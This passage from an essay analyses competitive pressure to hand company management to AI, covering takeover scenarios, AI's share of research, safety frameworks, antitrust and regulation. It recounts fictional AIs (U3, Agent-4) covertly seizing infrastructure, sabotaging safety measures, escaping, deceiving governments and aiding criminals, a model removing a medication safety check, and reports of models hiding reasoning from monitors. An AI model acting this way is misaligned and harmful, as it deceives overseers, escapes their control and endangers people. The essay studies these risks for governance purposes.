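*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a similar scenario in which the AI relies even less on argument. A system called U3 automates research at the company that built it. People worry about its aims and about reasoning they can't follow, but they largely ignore these concerns because commercial and geopolitical competition is so intense. U3 then covertly takes control of the company's infrastructure and sabotages the safety measures, so it doesn't need the board's consent.

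U3 does exploit rivalry later, when it uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers and weaken human resistance. This differs from the competition argument, which persuades people to hand over authority willingly. Clymer's company makes its mistake earlier, when people decide on their own that they can't stop to investigate.

### A race with several close competitors

In *AI 2027*, one American company, OpenBrain, is far ahead of the others. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain.

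Because the race is close, the companies hurry to release their models. Some executives want their engineers to have more time to fix the models, but others argue that the first company to market will attract the revenue and investment it needs to keep growing. After the release, a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update its medication software. The model removes a safety check to save time, and four patients die. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that it spends on safety from 4% to 9% and trains a new model. It can't rule out that the new model is better at hiding its faults, but it starts using the model internally because OpenBrain's lead is growing.

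The government is bolder than the companies. It has OpenBrain's Agent-4 and Elaris's Elara-3 examine each other, and experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. Officials shut Agent-4 down, even though they know this could give China the lead.

By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has escaped to computers around the world. It makes itself freely available and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that they can watch everything it does and switch it off at any time. It says they are free to refuse, but that countries that do will soon fall behind those that accept.

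Here an AI system, Agent-4, uses the competition argument to gain power, with countries as the competitors instead of companies. More than a dozen governments start to use Agent-4, at first for unimportant tasks. Agent-4 also secretly helps criminals and terrorists. This makes the threat it warns about real, and governments with more crime to fight will give it more power.

The United States makes a competing offer, setting aside 15% of its AI computing power for countries that accept inspections and giving them access to Elara-3. In the threshold model this reduces *L*, because a country that refuses Agent-4 no longer has to go without advanced AI. America's closest allies quickly accept. Other governments would rather depend on Agent-4 than on the United States, which suggests an alternative works only if people trust the supplier.

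The scenario's author partly disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of having more teams. The author agrees that more competitors make each company less willing to slow down, but argues that they also release powerful models to the public sooner, which alerts people to the danger, and build a wider range of models, which makes it more likely that one is safe. In the story, that model is Elara-3. The author admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. Even so, the AI systems in the story negotiate a settlement that leaves people with only a quarter of outer space. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic.

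An AI system could also take over its developer without escaping or fighting anybody. Chief executives of AI companies probably already ask their own models about tactics and strategy. If the advice is good, they may follow more of it each year, until the model is in effect running the company. Current models still have trouble with long projects and have little experience of managing particular people. Luna, the agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, forgot its own attendance policy. But a frontier developer will get better models before anyone else, and its managers are probably more willing than most to trust them.

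### How much AI research AI does

AI systems already do a large part of the work at frontier developers, although people still choose most of the tasks. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Claude had written more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase as of September 2026 and that it speeds up work on the next model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

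Agents need more help with longer tasks. In September, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. High-level research planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed over. Yet some habits of human oversight are already changing. Several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now provide much of that help. The pump maker's estimators lost their skills in much the same way, because they had less and less to do.

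The figures from both companies support the idea that AI can help a developer move faster. They don't show that the developer's lead over its rivals grows, because the rivals use AI too.

These companies are at several of the pump maker's five stages at once. Nobody could carefully read all the code Claude writes, so people probably check much of it by exception. Research strategy is closer to the advice stage. A company could stay at that stage for years while gradually losing the ability to judge the advice, because its researchers would have less direct experience of the experiments behind it.

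### Who makes the argument now

Developers have written a version of the competition argument into their safety frameworks, the published documents that describe the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more cautious than the other developer.

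In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to hold back models until adequate safeguards were ready. The policy now distinguishes between what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Rules like these can be reasonable, because if a careful company stops while a careless one carries on, the world may get the same dangerous technology from the careless one. But the rules also make each company's caution depend on what it believes about the others, as in the coordination game. If two companies each promise to be more cautious than the other, neither can cause the other to lower its safeguards, but a third company that makes no such promise could cause both to lower theirs. Somebody also has to decide whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. If that person relied on an AI system to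 do this, the system could influence how closely people supervised it.

Some employees fear that competition is already overriding safety. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that many staff there no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

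One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but do little to prevent AI from managing the developer. In *AI 2027*, nearly all the important transfers of power happen before OpenBrain releases the model to the public. Anthropic made a related point in its reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

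Executives have also argued publicly against racing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace on a single Saturday in September 2026. If they meant it, each would rather slow down together than race, and their main problem is a lack of trust in one another. But a company can endorse a slower pace without slowing down, and competition law may limit what they can agree on. Their endorsement is still some evidence that not everyone inside a race wants it to continue.

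All of these arguments come from people. No public evidence shows an AI system urging its developer to give it more power because a rival would otherwise win. The closest example is the experiment in which Migliarini and colleagues cast models as a proposed replacement and the models argued for their own adoption. But the researchers assigned the roles, and no company acted on the advice.

That is less reassuring than it may seem, because outsiders don't see what executives ask their unreleased models or what the models recommend. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or invent harmless explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If those accounts are right, a self-serving recommendation could be hard to recognise. A misaligned system might also have no need to make the argument, since so many people already make it.

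### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about whether to hand over control to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. They reason that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use if the cars crash less often than human drivers.

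These employees argue only from the premise that AI decides better, not from the threat of ruin by rivals. Mills collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and most of them argue the same way. In February he told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems could lead scientific research and give instructions to people. In an essay from the same year, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what the systems think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using values derived from human ones.

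One remark that does depend on rivals came in a CBS interview in February, when Amodei argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their adversaries deployed them first. Agent-5 makes a similar argument to American commanders in *AI 2027*, although a person can make it in good faith and may be right. Amodei has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

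Amodei rejected Mills's account the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thinks companies may need to slow or stop automation in some cases, including when AI helps to build its successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report, and Anthropic told Mills that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

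Rival executives took the opportunity to side with human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither man names Anthropic in the statements that Mills quotes. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of talking about human control without changing what they build. He has a point, since AI agents are taking on more of the research at OpenAI, but they are also doing so at Anthropic.

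The executives' motives are hard to determine. Some AI leaders privately worry that talk of giving up control will feed a public backlash, so they have a commercial reason to oppose it whatever they believe. People who dread a handover but expect one can also sound as if they are recommending it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, and that not all of them welcome it.

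Amodei distinguishes between governing society and completing a task, but managing a company like the pump maker falls between the two. It is much more than a task, because it includes choosing which tasks to do, but it falls well short of governing a country. Managing a frontier AI developer is closer to governing, since whoever sets its research priorities helps decide what AI systems everyone else will use. For now, people at OpenAI set those priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", as Fortune quotes the company. Keeping people in charge of those choices will be harder if a rival hands them to AI and pulls ahead.

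## What would let a firm refuse

A board that has been misled about its rivals needs better figures, but one that knows its rivals are adopting AI management and will undercut it needs something that restrains them or a customer who will pay it not to adopt AI management. These measures change different quantities in the threshold model: the firm's belief about *q*, the share of its rivals that adopt; *L*, its loss from holding out; and *k*, the cost of weaker control.

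### Independent figures and reversible trials

The pump maker's directors rely on their system's briefing partly because nobody publishes how many firms have adopted AI management. A national statistics office could collect that figure. The US Census Bureau already asks firms about their use of AI, and it could also ask whether an AI system can sign contracts, set prices or dismiss staff without a person's approval. It would publish only totals, so firms could learn how common AI management is without sharing their plans with rivals, which competition law discourages.

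Accurate adoption figures could also increase the pressure. If the threshold for following is half of a firm's rivals and 70% really have adopted, publishing that number will push the rest to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma the figures make no difference, because adopting is the better choice whatever the rivals do. But boards already hear far more about rivals that adopt than about rivals that wait, and official figures would mainly add news about those that wait.

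A board can also remove an adviser's stake in the answer by paying a fixed fee and barring the adviser from any later work on the handover. Such an adviser may know much less about the system than its supplier. To address this problem at frontier developers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do at some banks. They could examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Amodei wants governments to require the other developers to do the same.

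Trials help most when the firm can undo them. The pump maker could give its system control of one plant, with that authority expiring after six months unless the board renewed it. The estimators would stay on the payroll, and the system could not sign contracts that outlasted the trial. Halfway through, the plant would return to human management for a week so that the board could see how hard it would be to go back.

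Suppose AI management is equally likely to add 20% to the firm's value or take away 30%. Adopting it outright then loses 5% on average. Now suppose the firm can first run a trial that costs 2% of its value and correctly shows which outcome to expect four times in five. If the firm adopts only after a good trial, it gains 3% on average, which is better than either adopting at once or refusing.

A misaligned system could still behave well until its powers became permanent, but the trial limits the damage it could do before then, and the firm keeps the people who could replace it. If the trial goes well, the board should probably widen the system's limits a little and keep the expiry date.

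### Asking more than one AI model

A firm that consults several AI models may not get independent advice, because models learn from much of the same text and developers train them in similar ways. Suppose three models each wrongly recommend a handover 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together only 0.8% of the time. But if three-quarters of each model's errors come from a flaw that all three share, such as training on articles that are too enthusiastic about AI, they will be wrong together about 15% of the time. A board would then be badly mistaken to treat their agreement as near-proof.

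A second model from another developer might well catch a self-serving recommendation, because models differ greatly in how readily they recommend their own adoption. It would be much less likely to catch advice based on a management fashion that both models had learned.

Adding AI reviewers also makes the review process harder to check. Frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that people at these companies may struggle to understand and verify the whole arrangement. After consulting a second model, the pump maker would probably learn more from an accountant, or from a utility that turned down its bid, than from a third model.

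### Rules that bind every rival

When a firm's rivals really are gaining an advantage by cutting people out, a law can help the firm refuse to follow them, but better information can't. The law could require a person to decide on plant closures, dismissals and purchases above $1 million. If every rival obeys, none can get ahead by skipping the human decision, and a firm that would have kept its managers anyway loses nothing by obeying.

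Anthropic's own conduct illustrates the difference. In late November 2026 it adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted alone. Other considerations may explain part of the gap, but one would expect such a gap if waiting puts a firm at a disadvantage mainly when its rivals don't wait too.

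The EU AI Act contains the best-known rules on human oversight. Suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act, overseers should also know about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

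The Act's high-risk list includes systems that recruit, promote or dismiss workers, or that allocate tasks according to individual behaviour. The pump maker's system would probably fall under the Act when it started dismissing staff. The list does not include pricing pumps, choosing a foundry or planning strategy. Even for dismissals, the oversight rules require only that a person be able to step in, not that a person make the decision.

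These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. So a board deciding this winter can't yet count on them to restrain its rivals.

Legal duties of this kind can end with someone signing a list nobody has read. A stricter rule could require managers to record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, for at least a random tenth of decisions. That would be slow and fairly expensive, but unlike laws on who may be a director, it would keep some estimators in practice and let the firm continually compare people's judgement with the system's.

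Firms the rule doesn't cover are a bigger problem. In the threshold model's original example, a firm bound by the rule loses 5% of its value if a fifth of its rivals operate in countries without the rule and adopt AI, and 12.5% if half do. Such losses give it a strong reason to lobby for repeal. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a conference paper, predicts that companies will use their growing economic power to win over governments and public opinion.

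Lawmakers can make the rule harder to escape by applying it to goods sold in their market, wherever the maker is based. If every pump sold in Europe had to come from a firm where people made the named decisions, a pump maker would gain nothing by moving its head office abroad. The AI Act goes partway, because it covers foreign suppliers whose systems produce output for use in the EU. It doesn't cover a foreign pump maker that lets AI dismiss workers in its own country and then sells its pumps in the EU. Inspectors would also have trouble establishing who really made a decision at a foreign firm.

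Liability works differently, by making firms pay for harm that outsiders would otherwise bear. In the version of the model where weaker control costs an adopter only 3, every firm adopts. If each adopter also causes 10 in harm to other people and has to pay for it, its cost rises to 13. The game then changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game with a threshold of 0.4, in which no firm gains by adopting if the others hold back. Making the AI's supplier pay could have a similar effect, because the supplier would charge more for risky systems or refuse to sell them.

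New EU product liability rules, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026, count software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective system will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence. The rules don't compensate a business for lost profits, so the pump maker would still have to protect itself by contract.

Amodei argues that regulation should add to existing liability rather than replace it. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI, quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and adds that liability alone isn't enough. A firm can't pay more than it owns, and damages come after the harm, so nobody would be able to collect them after an AI takeover.

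### Agreements between competitors

Rivals could also promise each other to keep people in charge, and in a coordination game a believable promise would be enough. Critch, who wrote the Production Web story, thinks extra researchers would do more good working on bargains like this than making AI more obedient. He argued that companies already have commercial reasons to build obedient systems, but no single company is responsible for arranging a bargain among all of them. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems obey. Another commenter replied that loyal AI systems could work out how to cooperate on their owners' behalf. That may be possible, but any deal would still have to be legal.

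Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and good intentions are a weak defence for such agreements. In the 1970s, an American engineers' society barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. If pump makers agreed to keep AI out of their bidding, a utility that had to wait nine days for a quote could bring a similar case.

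Frontier developers already face such a claim. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that customers get less for their subscriptions as a result. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

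The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In the coordination game, firms would use public statements like these to reassure one another. The plaintiffs present them as evidence of a conspiracy. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The court will have to decide whether four executives made an agreement by endorsing the same idea on the same day.

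Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and, in his essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which he said it wouldn't need to join. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies could start talking without an exemption. A waiver for conversations would let developers compare their precautions and correct false beliefs about one another. It wouldn't by itself let them agree on a speed limit for AI development or punish anyone who broke it, and in a prisoner's dilemma they would need to do both.

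Washington has been hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But some senators tried earlier in the year to add a narrow version to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

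In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of competition experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One respondent said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought even balancing safety against competition would set a dangerous precedent, because regulators could then weigh any fashionable social goal in the same way. A third said the big developers had already shown that they lack the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance.

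Some lawyers think the companies already have more freedom than they suggest. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow joint safety work, with varying degrees of protection. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but still proposes a structure for safety talks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are rewriting their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

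Pump makers could use some of the same routes. A standards body could define what a "human-approved bid" involves and let each firm decide whether to offer one. The firms could also lobby together for a law. Both are safer than a private promise but take longer than the eighteen months in the briefing.

### The Manchester Compact

Governments can make agreements that companies can't. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to accept the principle that people must always keep control of AI. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

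- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute has told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If so, countries would agree to the first guardrail before anyone knows how to guarantee it.

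Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs both the United States and China on board. In 2023 Britain persuaded both to sign a declaration on AI safety, but the declaration imposed no limits. President Trump has since dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and the US administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points to a hotline the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents, and to a White House accord that favours outside evaluators. A compact on reporting and inspection therefore seems more likely than one that slows anybody down. G20 agreements are also usually political promises that no court enforces.

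Britain has chosen to seek this agreement before it passes its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting protects British firms from being the only ones under a strict rule, but it could also leave them without any rule for a long time.

Researchers disagree about how much depends on an international deal. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower work, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China insisted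 on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

A crisis might change what governments will accept. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends preparing treaty texts and agreed "red lines" now, so that leaders have something to sign after a disaster. This could work for a sudden accident, but firms that slowly lose control of their own management might never produce an emergency that prompts leaders to negotiate.

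Even a successful compact would mostly bind companies that build AI. The pump maker would benefit if its system became easier to correct. But a safer system also lowers *k*, so more boards would choose AI management, and they would have good reason to if the system really were safer.

### Buyers who pay for human control

A firm can afford to refuse AI control if someone pays it enough to do so. A water utility buying pumps, for example, could create a premium for human control by requiring a named engineer to approve each bid. It might do this because it will rely on the pumps for decades and may want someone to call when one fails.

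There is little evidence that buyers already do this. Casper and Mindermann report that doubts about the reliability, security and trustworthiness of AI agents have become a barrier to adopting them. But these doubts are held by firms considering using agents, and would fade if the agents became dependable. They don't show that a customer would pay more for a pump because people run the company that made it.

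Insurers have started to treat AI as a separate risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer could apply such an exclusion only to decisions that no person had approved, which would give firms a financial reason to keep human approval. Some loan agreements already let a bank demand its money back if control of a company changes hands, and a bank could extend that clause to handing control to an AI system. But insurers and banks want to avoid losses, so they would start charging human-managed firms more if AI-managed firms went bankrupt less often.

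Investors don't always punish caution. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so one morning's rise is very weak evidence.

Employees may have more influence. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but says candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead rivals to overrate its importance. The method also relies on recruits whom several companies badly want, and a firm that is replacing its staff with AI has fewer of them to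 lose.

### The case against limits

All these measures assume that the benefits of slowing the spread of AI management outweigh the losses. If AI runs firms better, a limit gives up the savings and makes goods more expensive. Some of the losses would be more serious than higher prices. Amodei, who wants AI to advance more slowly, also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

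Rules also cost more than their supporters tend to admit. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that broad definitions in a set of New York City bills could cover routine business software, and that firms can't estimate the cost of standards nobody has written yet. Compliance also burdens smaller firms more, since a cost of $500,000 a year would be 0.5% of revenue for a firm with $100 million in sales but only 0.005% for one a hundred times as large.

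For that reason, established companies may welcome rules that their challengers can't afford. The Trump administration described the developers' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* claims that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". A requirement for human decisions would likewise protect the pump maker from a start-up with no managers. It would also protect the pump maker's managers, who would therefore have a personal interest in telling legislators that they are essential.

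Human approval can also make decisions worse. Suppose a manager reviews 100 of the system's decisions and overrules ten. If the system was right about seven and the manager about three, the review has added a net four mistakes. When the decisions concern who gets hired or whether a pump is safe, other people suffer from those mistakes.

These objections are strongest against broad rules. A law that covers only dismissals, plant closures and very large contracts would not affect the small, urgent decisions for which human approval is most burdensome. Legislators can exempt small firms or pay for the inspections out of taxes. As for lost growth, Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies to the investor David Sacks that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The comparison is fair but limited, because a thriving industry might have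 done even better with lighter rules.

A government can repeal a rule that turns out to be too strict, whereas by definition people can't undo an AI takeover. That argues for caution, but it doesn't justify every limit, because delay can also do permanent harm, such as when a patient dies waiting for a cure.

A legislature could let the rule on a particular kind of decision lapse once published trials showed that AI made better decisions of that kind than people did. That might take a few months for spare-part prices, but it might never happen for plant closures, which are too rare to compare.
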